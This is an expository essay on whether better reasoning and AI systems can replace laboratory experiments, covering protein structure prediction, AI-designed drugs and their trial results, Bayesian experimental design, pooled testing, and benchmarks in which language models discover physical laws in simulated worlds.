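AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure are the best-known case of a computer replacing laboratory work in biology. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. The AlphaFold database now contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) says over 3 million researchers have used it.

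But AlphaFold was trained on experimental results. Since 1971, biologists have deposited protein structures they have determined in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's managers estimate that each structure costs roughly $100,000 to determine, so determining them all again would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they are probably close in the folded protein. These sequences are the result of natural selection, which has acted on far more variants than any laboratory could test.

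These experiments have still made a remarkable number of predictions possible, more than a thousand for every measured structure. AlphaFold's success also depended on better thinking, since other groups had the same archive and did much worse. But Isomorphic Labs acknowledges that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike those it was trained on.

IsoDDE seems to have reduced this problem. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted the drug's position in 23.3% of the complexes least similar to known ones, and IsoDDE did so in 50%. Isomorphic also reports that IsoDDE's affinity predictions were about equally accurate for familiar and unfamiliar molecules. In another test, IsoDDE found a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon using only the protein's sequence. Researchers had believed for 15 years that cereblon had one main binding site for drugs, and a separate team had only just found the second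 pocket by experiment.

These are company figures for a system that outsiders can't examine. Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison because Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its training data, so better results might reflect more data. Scientists quoted in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* disagree about whether extra data explains the results. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had tried to get access to other companies' private structures, so nobody outside knows how much these helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that they were essential, because his team is still finding large improvements with public data. If Corso is right, IsoDDE is a good example of better thinking getting more from the same experiments, but if private structures made the difference, much of the improvement came from other people's experiments.

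### How many molecules do chemists have to make?

The number of molecules that chemists make before choosing one for development is a fairly direct measure of how much laboratory work computation replaces. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind rentosertib, says that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Other companies that rely on computation give similar numbers:

| Programme | Molecules made | Time to choose a candidate |
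|---|---|---|
| Insilico, typical programme | 60–200 | 12–18 months |
| Schrödinger, MALT1 inhibitor for blood cancers | 78 | 10 months |
| Exscientia, CDK7 inhibitor for cancer | 136 | about a year |
| Conventional programme, according to Exscientia | 2,500–5,000 | about 5 years |

Schrödinger says it evaluated 8.2 billion molecules by computer before making its 78. Taken at face value, the table means that computation cut the number of molecules made by a factor of at least 12, and perhaps much more.

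The figures in all four rows come from companies, and the last comes from one that was selling the alternative. Insilico gives a shorter time for conventional programmes, 2.5 to 4 years. Companies advertise their best projects, and some proteins are much easier to design drugs for than others. Two of the three named targets, CDK7 and rentosertib's target TNIK, are kinases, one of the most thoroughly studied families of drug targets, so part of the saving comes from measurements chemists made on earlier kinases. A fair trial would give several teams the same unfamiliar target and count the molecules each made, but companies have little reason to run one.

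Even so, a tenfold or greater reduction in the number of tests is plausible, since a chemist who uses good predictions to choose among 1,000 designs can avoid about 50 tests. Chemists still need more than one or two tests, partly because the molecule must do much more than bind to its target.

### Why is tight binding not enough?

The discovery of rentosertib shows that chemists can solve the binding problem early in a project. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software generated molecules to fit published crystal structures of TNIK. Some bound TNIK at nanomolar concentrations in the first rounds of tests. But these molecules dissolved poorly, broke down quickly in liver extracts, and interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs from the body. The chemists then had to fix these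 problems without losing the binding.

A pill has to dissolve, get through the wall of the gut, survive the liver and reach the right tissue at a high enough concentration. It also has to avoid causing harm along the way. Human cells make about 20,000 kinds of protein, and a drug that fits a pocket in one may fit pockets in others. Ren and colleagues tested rentosertib on a large panel of kinases and followed up 42 of them in detail. The drug inhibited TNIK most strongly, but it also inhibited several other kinases.

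Better prediction should help with many of these problems. Chemists know the structures of some proteins that often cause side effects, such as a channel in heart muscle that many drugs block by accident, and can check a design against those proteins before making it. Toxicity is harder to predict when nobody knows which protein or tissue to check.

The target may also be the wrong one. Verubecestat, which Merck developed for Alzheimer's disease, blocks an enzyme that helps make amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. The drug was difficult to design because it had to get into the brain and fit a large pocket in the enzyme. In a trial with nearly 2,000 patients, it cut amyloid in the spinal fluid by more than 60%, but patients' memory and daily functioning declined as fast as on placebo, which even a perfect prediction of binding would not have revealed.

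### Where do drugs fail?

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, counted how many drugs passed each stage of testing between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | What it mainly tests | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, often in healthy volunteers | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence of an effect in patients | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Whether the benefit holds up in large trials | 58% |
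| Regulatory review | All the evidence together | 91% |

Multiplying these gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 drugs that enter Phase 1. A later count by the data company Norstella gives 6.7% for 2014 to 2023.

If better design prevented every failure in Phase 1 and changed nothing else, the 7.9% would rise to 15%. Preventing every failure in Phase 2 instead would raise it to 27%. For most drugs, Phase 2 is the first test of whether the target matters to the disease. Richard Harrison found that among drugs that failed in Phase 2 or 3 between 2013 and 2015 for a known reason, 52% failed because they didn't work well enough and 24% because they weren't safe.

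The early record of AI-discovered drugs fits this picture. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, far above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. Even if AI made no difference in Phase 2, four or more drugs out of ten would succeed about a third of the time. The Phase 1 result is more impressive, though it may partly reflect that small companies sometimes continue with a drug that a large one would drop.

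### A better model or a bigger screen?

Before testing a drug in patients, researchers test it on a stand-in, such as a protein in a dish, a cell or a mouse. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley define a stand-in's "predictive validity" as the correlation between its results and those in patients. They argue that a change of only 0.1 in this correlation can matter as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

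The calculation for the 1,000 designs shows why. This time r is the correlation between the model and the drug's real benefit to patients. The table gives the average benefit of the candidate that scores best, in standard deviations above a typical candidate:

| Candidates screened | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
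| 100,000 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.6 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates, and going from 0.3 to 0.4 helps nearly as much as screening a hundred times as many. The bell curve is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend much on its exact shape as long as extreme candidates are rare.

This helps explain a puzzle that Scannell and others described in 2012. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools for making and screening molecules became hundreds of times more productive over much of that period. Searching faster doesn't help much if the model used to judge the candidates is poor.

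The same reasoning limits what a better predictor of binding can do. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.7 with real binding, and binding correlates at 0.2 with benefit to patients. If the predictions are related to benefit only through binding, their correlation with benefit is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A perfect predictor would raise this to 0.2. It would make a chemist's work much easier, but most of the uncertainty about whether patients benefit would remain.

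A good reasoner could improve a model's predictive validity by noticing, for example, that a disease in mice differs from the human disease in an important way. But researchers can only measure that validity by giving drugs to patients. For diseases where every drug has failed, they have no success to compare the models with.

### Rentosertib: a new target

Rentosertib is the most advanced test of whether AI can choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software ranked targets using measurements of patients' tissue, networks of protein interactions, and the scientific literature. Among kinases, it ranked TNIK first. Nobody had studied TNIK as a target for this disease in patients, though earlier laboratory work had linked it to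 scarring.

Choosing the target, designing the molecule and nominating it for development took about 18 months. In mice with damaged lungs, the drug reduced the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three quarters at higher doses. These results are encouraging, but the scars researchers cause in mice tend to heal partly on their own, and many drugs that helped such mice have failed in people.

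*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week Phase 2a trial in China with 71 patients in four groups. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by 98.4 mL in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The uncertainty is large because each group had only about 18 patients, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true difference anywhere from about −10 to 250 mL. The drug met the trial's main goal, which was safety, although *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity among the drug's rare side effects.

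Twelve weeks is also short, and an early benefit can disappear. Another drug for scarred lungs, pamufetinib, slowed the loss of lung capacity until week 10 of a recent trial. By week 26, patients on the higher dose had lost more than the control group, an estimated 158 mL against 64 mL, according to *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*.

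The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will therefore treat patients for 52 weeks. It should include 320 patients, and Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial's main measure will be the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Insilico nominated the drug for development in early 2021, after 18 months of discovery and design, so testing would take about nine years in all. Insilico's own scientists wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that advances in design don't matter if the drugs can't pass clinical trials.

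### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along and has better evidence behind it. Psoriasis is a disease in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches of skin. The drug blocks TYK2, a kinase that passes on signals between immune cells. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger, using free-energy calculations among other methods, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion up front.

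The designers knew much more about this target. People with a common variant of the TYK2 gene that weakens the protein are less likely to develop psoriasis, so there was already evidence from humans that a drug with a similar effect could work. Bristol Myers Squibb had developed another TYK2 inhibitor, deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu), which American regulators approved in 2022. The main open question was whether a molecule that blocked TYK2 more selectively and for longer would work better.

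In a Phase 3 plaque psoriasis trial that compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it keeps one immune signal blocked. Gardner (2026) notes in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that Takeda had long believed its drug was superior. So the designers reasoned their way to a correct prediction about patients, but they built on years of human data about TYK2.

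Takeda still had to run trials, and its application for approval draws on Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

### Which steps can better reasoning shorten?

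Better reasoning already shortens the middle of the process. Researchers often predict a protein's structure instead of measuring it, and chemists make perhaps a tenth as many molecules as before. If IsoDDE's results hold up outside the company, these gains should extend to less familiar proteins. Fixing problems such as poor solubility should also take fewer rounds of making and testing molecules, because chemists can measure these properties quickly and have a lot of past data on them.

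A perfect reasoner could probably reduce the design stage to a few weeks and a handful of molecules. For a drug like rentosertib, this would save more than a year out of ten. It would also let companies try many more targets, and the molecules would be less likely to fail for avoidable reasons. But each new target would still need its own trial in patients, and most of these trials would fail if companies chose targets no better than they do now.

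Better reasoning could make the largest difference in choosing targets, which doesn't always require new experiments. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval if human genetics supported the link between target and disease. Existing databases hold the DNA and medical records of millions of people, and researchers have not found everything in them. A better analyst could use them to identify more targets like TYK2, which would avoid many failed trials.

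Genetic evidence can still mislead, because a gene acts from conception and a drug starts much later. Merck's case for verubecestat was also partly genetic. A rare variant found in Iceland reduces amyloid production and protects carriers from Alzheimer's disease. But carriers make less amyloid all their lives, while the patients in Merck's trial were already ill. Before the trial, some scientists suspected the treatment would come too late and others thought it would help, and Merck had to treat patients for a year and a half to find out.

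## How does a better reasoner get more from each experiment?

Merck's trial of verubecestat took a year and a half to answer one question, and better thinking might not have shortened it. Other experiments are easier to avoid, speed up or combine. Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to do this in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

### Six ways to save experiments

Sometimes old data contain the answer. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers cold and numb, while others reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without running an experiment, but doctors still needed a trial to find out that it helped some patients and not others. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of robots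 that learn to move in simulation, using physics people have already measured.

A reasoner can also look for a faster test. HIV researchers used to wait for patients to fall ill or die, and now usually measure the virus in their blood for a year or less. But a faster test can measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. In a trial of two of these drugs, 7.7% of the treated patients died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo.

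Many quick, unreliable tests can together be as good as a slow, reliable one. If 11 independent tests each give the right answer 80% of the time, the majority will be right 98.8% of the time. Genome sequencers typically read each stretch of DNA about 30 times for this reason. But as with the apple videos, repetition doesn't remove systematic errors. For example, some sequencers tend to miscount long runs of the same letter every time they read them.

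One experiment can answer several questions. In ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither. Every patient helped to test both drugs, so the researchers needed only half as many patients as two separate trials of that size. Aspirin reduced deaths from heart and circulatory disease by 23%, the clot-dissolving drug by 25%, and the two together by 42%. We would expect this if neither drug affected how well the other worked, since 1 − 0.77 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42. Detecting an interaction as large as a drug's own effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the drug's effect. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to run many tests at once, even if the results are very hard to untangle.

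Better equipment can speed up the experiments themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with improved equipment. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. But the machines read DNA in short pieces, and scientists couldn't fit together the most repetitive stretches. About 8% of the genome was missing until 2022.

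Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest skipping the tests and building something that will work whichever of your ten best guesses is right. The first GPS satellite did this on a small scale, with a switch for Einstein's correction. Flu vaccine manufacturers do it too. They have to start months before anyone knows which strains will spread, so they put three or four into each dose. This approach fails when none of the guesses is right. In the winter of 2014–15, most flu in the United States came from a strain that the vaccine matched poorly, and vaccination prevented only about 19% of the cases that led people to see a doctor. The number of possibilities to prepare for also grows quickly with the number of uncertainties, since ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers.

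Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that software engineers test constantly because testing is cheap, while space probe designers put far more thought into getting everything right before launch. This is reasonable evidence that people replace tests with thinking when tests become expensive, although space engineers also spend years testing their hardware on the ground.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

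To use these methods well, a reasoner has to compare the experiments it could run. The statistician Dennis Lindley described how to do so in 1956, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. If the aim is simply to learn, the best experiment is the one expected to yield the most information. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian experimental design.

The method measures uncertainty by entropy. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

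H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For 1,024 equally probable hypotheses this is 10 bits, and for a single certain one it is 0. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines the expected information gain of an experiment as the average reduction in entropy:

EIG = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result),

where the sum covers every possible result. To use the formula, a reasoner does the following for each experiment it could run:

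1. List the possible results and calculate how probable each one is, given its current beliefs.
2. Work out what it would believe after each result, and how much uncertainty would remain.
3. Average the remaining uncertainty over the results, and subtract it from the current uncertainty.

It then runs the experiment with the largest gain, updates its beliefs and starts again.

The expected gain also equals the reasoner's uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reasoner knew which hypothesis was true. A good experiment therefore has a result that the reasoner can't predict now but could predict if it knew the truth. Tossing a coin is a useless experiment on a new drug, because someone who knew everything about the drug couldn't predict the toss any better.

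The formula covers only the hypotheses on the reasoner's list, so it doesn't measure the value of discovering something nobody has thought of.

### One contaminated sample among 1,024

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 water samples contains a bacterium, and each test result is either "yes" or "no". Testing the samples one at a time takes up to 1,023 tests, and about 512 on average. The last sample never needs a test, because if all the others are clean, it must be the contaminated one.

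A laboratory can instead mix a little water from many samples and test the mixture. If the test never makes mistakes, its expected information gain depends only on how evenly it divides the possibilities. Testing one sample gains 0.011 bits on average, testing a pool of 256 gains 0.81 bits, and testing a pool of 512 gains a full bit, so the best first test uses a pool of 512. Whatever the result, 512 samples remain possible, and the best second test uses a pool of 256 of them. Halving the remaining samples with each test leaves one after ten tests.

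Better planning alone cuts the number of tests from as many as 1,023 to ten. But no reasoner can guarantee finding the sample in nine, because nine yes-or-no tests have only 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of results. At least two of the 1,024 samples would share a sequence, and the tests couldn't tell them apart.

A better prior can reduce the average number of tests, though. Suppose a reasoner studies the delivery records and becomes 90% sure that the contaminated sample is one of 16 from a particular well. It tests those 16 as a pool. The reasoner then needs four more tests if the result is positive and ten more if it is negative. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6 tests, but the worst case rises from 10 to 11.

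The minimum number of tests also depends on the instrument. A test with 32 distinguishable results could in principle identify the sample in two tries, since 32² = 1,024. Unreliable tests raise the minimum. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong result one time in ten, it provides at most 0.53 bits, so identifying the sample with near certainty takes about 19 tests or more on average.

The economist Robert Dorfman proposed pooling samples in 1943 to find army recruits with syphilis, and many laboratories pooled swabs during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used small pools, partly because mixing dilutes the sample and can hide an infection. Pooling stops helping when infections are common. Suppose a laboratory tests people in pools of ten and retests everyone in a positive pool. If 1% of people are infected, this takes about 0.2 tests per person. If 30% are infected, it takes 1.07, more than testing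 everyone separately.

### The Model Discovery Agent

In the pooling example, the reasoner starts with a complete list of hypotheses. Scientists rarely have one. In August 2026 the computer scientist Kevin Murphy posted a system that uses a language model to supply the list. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes it as a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the system and some initial data, and proposes several possible laws.
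2. A statistical program fits each law to the data and calculates how probable it is. Laws with more adjustable numbers have to fit better to earn the same probability.
3. The program chooses the experiment on which the probable laws disagree most, which is a quick approximation to the greatest expected information gain.
4. After the experiment, the program updates the probabilities. If even the best law predicts badly, the language model proposes new ones.

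In one of Murphy's simulated worlds, the force between two particles was proportional to the product of their charges and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. All the early measurements used charges of 1, so a law that ignored charge fitted them equally well. The agent therefore changed a charge. Raising one charge from 1 to 4 makes the force four times as strong under the true law but leaves it unchanged under the other.

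Murphy tested the agent on six such worlds and compared it with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, the same language model that the agent used for its proposals. After eight experiments each, the agent's predictions were accurate enough to pass in 93% of runs and the language model's in 31%. When Murphy let the language model run several experiments per round, it took about 41 experiments to reach an accuracy close to the benchmark's best published result. The agent reached that accuracy with eight. The hand-made menu of 13 experiments that the agent chose from doesn't explain its success, because the language model passed in only 22% of runs with the same menu.

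Another set of tasks comes from *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026). An agent can set seven conditions of a simulated enzyme reaction, such as temperature and acidity, and has to find the rate law, the formula for the reaction's speed. Kabra and colleagues' own agent also looks for experiments on which its hypotheses disagree. On these tasks and two other sets, the best earlier methods of choosing experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many measurements to match it. Murphy's agent recovered the correct form of the rate law in about 56% of cases, a level it reached after roughly eight experiments, while Kabra and colleagues' agent did so in 42% after 60.

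Part of this gap may come from a better prior. Murphy's agent started with the nine standard rate laws that the designers used to build all 57 laws in the benchmark.

It's also unclear how much of the saving comes from choosing experiments well. On 12 of the enzyme tasks, Murphy found that choosing experiments by disagreement instead of at random reduced the squared prediction error after 15 measurements by 69% or 87%, depending on the statistical method. But in the force worlds and a third set of tasks about simulated neurons, the language model chose experiments about as well as the formula did. So most of the agent's advantage over the language model in the force worlds must have come from analysing the same kind of data better. That advantage also shrinks when the language model improves. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, passed in 81% of runs by itself, compared with 94% for Murphy's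 agent.

All of these experiments ran in simulators. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators leave out much of the noise, cost and failure of a physical laboratory.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

The simulators also returned results almost immediately. In a real laboratory, the total time depends on how many experiments must run one after another. Murphy's agent planned each experiment after seeing the previous result, so if each took a week, eight would take eight weeks, however quickly the agent thought.

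Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point and illustrate it with a shopping trip. If you spend two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour inside, a car ten times as fast cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, not 18. Similarly, thinking a thousand times faster doesn't shorten the waiting time unless the reasoner also finds a way to wait less.

A better reasoner can sometimes run all its tests at once. The laboratory with 1,024 water samples could number them from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. It would then make one pool for each digit, containing every sample with a 1 in that position. A positive test means that the contaminated sample's digit is 1, and a negative test means that it is 0, so the ten results give the sample's number. This takes ten tests, like repeated halving, but only one round of waiting. The pools work because each provides information that the others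 don't. *CO-BED* (2023) describes the general method of choosing a batch of experiments by how much information they provide together, since experiments that look good individually may duplicate one another.

The scheme fails if two samples are contaminated because, for example, samples 1 and 2 together would produce the same results as sample 3 alone. A laboratory that plans each test after seeing the last result can still find both in 20 tests, but the known schemes that fix every pool in advance need more.

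Running tests in parallel usually trades money for time in this way. Suppose a food company wants the weakest of 1,024 concentrations of a preservative that keeps a sauce fresh for four weeks, and already knows that the strongest one works. Each test takes four weeks. The company could repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range, or divide the range into more parts and test all the boundaries at once:

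| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 weeks |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 20 weeks |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 4 weeks |

Halving the time from 40 weeks to 20 takes only five extra tests, but halving it from eight weeks to four takes 961. Spending more can't bring it below four weeks unless somebody finds a faster test. A company with a good prior could do better than the figures in the table by concentrating its tests where it expects to find the answer.

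Some steps can't start until researchers have the previous result. For instance, they use a Phase 1 trial to decide which doses are safe enough to test in Phase 2. Preparing for several outcomes can shorten the gaps between steps. In 2020 manufacturers began producing COVID-19 vaccines before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with governments covering much of the risk. This saved months of production time, but the trials still had to finish.

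### Processes that take their own time

Ageing is particularly hard to study quickly. Suppose a drug cuts 80-year-olds' annual risk of dying by a tenth, from about 5% to 4.5%. By a standard calculation, a one-year trial would need about 57,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this, while a five-year trial would need about 12,500. Researchers can save four years by recruiting more than four times as many people.

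This works only if the drug acts quickly. If it prevents damage that takes 20 years to build up, a one-year trial won't show the benefit however many people take part. Researchers could look for something in the blood that predicts how long people live, and check it against samples that long-running studies collected decades ago. A better reasoner might find such a marker without waiting for new data. But the old samples wouldn't show whether a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life. It might not, just as suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs didn't prevent deaths.

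## Do more capable AI systems need fewer experiments?

Experiments in a simulated world take few resources, so researchers can give several AI systems the same unfamiliar law to discover and the same number of observations, then count how often each succeeds. They can't compare human scientists this way by repeating an ageing trial with ten different people in charge to see who needs the fewest patients. Several groups tested AI systems in simulated worlds in 2026 and found that stronger models generally learned more from the same data. But the strongest models often got their best results by running more experiments, and many attempts failed because the model stopped too soon.

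### Forty-four laws, true and altered

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 44 families of scientific laws. Twenty are classics, such as the laws for pendulums and electric charges. The other 24 come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' training data ended. One of these gives the speed at which ciliates, a kind of single-celled organism, swim through a narrow channel.

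Every law has a true version and an altered one. For example, a real pendulum's period doesn't depend on the mass of its bob. One alteration makes the period grow with the fourth root of the mass, so a bob 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to swing. The model gets the same description of the set-up in both versions, so it can detect the change only from data.

Each model tried to discover the laws under three conditions. It had no data in the first and four observations, which the researchers had fixed in advance, in the second. In the third it chose its own experiments, with no set limit, and could stop only when it was confident enough in one hypothesis. Under every condition it then submitted a formula, which passed if all its predictions for new inputs fell within a set tolerance. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed for the 24 recent laws, with three attempts at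 each.

| Model | True laws, no data | True laws, four preset observations | True laws, own experiments | Altered laws, no data | Altered laws, four preset observations | Altered laws, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 71 | 90 | 0 | 36 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 71 | 85 | 0 | 29 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 54 | 36 | 0 | 29 | 22 |
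| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 64 | 26 | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0 | 46 | 36 | 0 | 28 | 22 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 32 | 25 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 6 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 3 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 4 |

With no data, GPT-6 Astra found the true laws about as often as the two Qwen models did with four observations. This is the clearest case in these tests of thinking and background knowledge replacing experiments.

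The results are similar on a finer measure, the prediction score, which is 1/(1 + e), where e is the average error in units of the tolerance. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that is off by the tolerance everywhere scores 0.5. Without data, scores on the recent true laws ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3.6 Plus to 0.32 for Astra. Four observations raised Qwen3.6 Plus's score to 0.26 and Astra's to 0.91, so the stronger model started with a better guess and gained more from the same data.

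On the altered laws, no model passed without data. K2-Horizon's prediction score was 0.05 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.09. Better thinking could hardly have helped, because the description contains no clue to the alteration.

Astra then reached 42% on the altered laws with four observations, compared with 90% on the true ones. The model and the number of observations were the same, so Astra probably needed fewer observations for the true laws largely because it was familiar with the physics, which rests on other people's past experiments. But the altered laws may also have been harder to find, because Zhao and colleagues made many of them by inserting an extra function into the true one, and a more complicated law usually takes more observations to find.

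Even on the 20 classic laws, which must have appeared in every model's training, no model passed more than 60% of the time without data. This is probably because the tasks also involve constants that nobody could derive, such as how fast a particular object cools. With four observations, four of the models passed every time.

### Who should choose the experiments?

On both the true and altered laws, the top three models in the table did better when they chose their own experiments, and the other six did worse. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the six, fell from 64% to 26% on the true laws.

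Some of the weaker models may have struggled with the longer procedure. In an easier version of the task, the model sees the true and altered formulas and has to find out which one holds. Qwen3.6 Plus passed this version for 42% of the true classic laws without any data, but for only 2% when it could run experiments, although that option can't have made the question harder. But Terra passed 95% of the same tasks when it ran its own experiments, so something other than the procedure must have gone wrong when it had to find the recent laws without seeing any formulas.

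The top three models' gains don't show that they chose their experiments well, because they could make as many observations as they liked. Successful attempts on the altered laws mostly took between 9 and 64 experiments, and a few of Astra's took more than 256. When Zhao and colleagues compared equal numbers of observations, preset data led to better results. With eight observations on the altered laws, Astra passed 65% of the time with preset data and 31% with data it chose itself.

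However, that comparison is biased against the model's own choices. With preset data, Astra had to answer after eight observations. When it chose its own observations, it had no reason to stop by the eighth, and an attempt that went on to a ninth counts as a failure at eight even if Astra could already have given the right formula. The researchers may also have placed the preset observations where they were especially informative. The results therefore show that Astra didn't find the altered laws quickly, but not that it chooses experiments badly.

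Astra needed few experiments when it had a short list of hypotheses. In the easier version, it identified the right formula for more than 95% of the recent laws after a single experiment. The answer in that version is one bit of information, so one well-chosen experiment can provide it. Astra used most of the other experiments to find a formula worth testing.

Running more experiments didn't guarantee success. Across all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna used an average of 14.9 observations per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol used 4.4, yet Sol did far better. This fits the idea that more capable systems need fewer experiments, but Astra, which did better than Sol on the recent laws, used 7.7.

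Zhao and colleagues report that successful attempts stopped after 1.3 to 2.5 observations on average, while unsuccessful ones ran to between 7 and 20. They conclude that the models' inferences, rather than a lack of evidence, hold them back. This seems too quick, because attempts at harder laws take more observations and also fail more often. More evidence clearly helped with altered laws, where Astra's score rose from 42% with four preset observations to 65% with eight.

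Astra also did a lot more thinking when it chose its own experiments. Including grading, an attempt cost $4.47 on average, compared with $0.40 when Astra received four observations. In a real laboratory, the extra four dollars would be trivial if spending it saved even one experiment.

A formula can pass without being the right law. On the recent altered laws, Astra's formula passed in 99% of attempts but matched the true expression in only 17%. On the classic altered laws, the figures were 95% and 2%. Zhao and colleagues note that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow almost any smooth curve over a limited range. That may be good enough for an engineer who stays within the range, but outside it a polynomial is often badly wrong, and someone would need to take new measurements. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law had a similar weakness.

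### Twenty-two invented worlds

In May 2026, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues) tested models on laws that differ more deeply from real physics, using 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one world, the force between particles regularly reverses direction. Another contains invisible matter, and a third has a drift that carries everything one way.

The model isn't told any of this. In each round it places test particles, sets their speeds and charges, and decides when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions with 5% random error. After at most 16 rounds, the model submits a program that predicts the particles' motion and a short explanation of the physics. To pass, it needs accurate predictions and an explanation that another AI model scores at least 0.9 out of 1 using a human-written marking scheme.

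On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 22%. GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed about 1% with the same number of rounds available. This improvement agrees with the results from Murphy's simulated force worlds, where Claude Fable 5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.7.

In five attempts at each world, Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 8. But five attempts can use up to 80 rounds of experiments, and in real research someone would still have to work out which of the five answers was right. The extra attempts also helped less than one might expect. If every world had been equally hard, a 26% chance of success would have given

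1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ ≈ 78%

after five independent attempts, and the actual figure was 50%. So some worlds were nearly out of reach, particularly those with hidden kinds of particle, invisible matter or extra dimensions.

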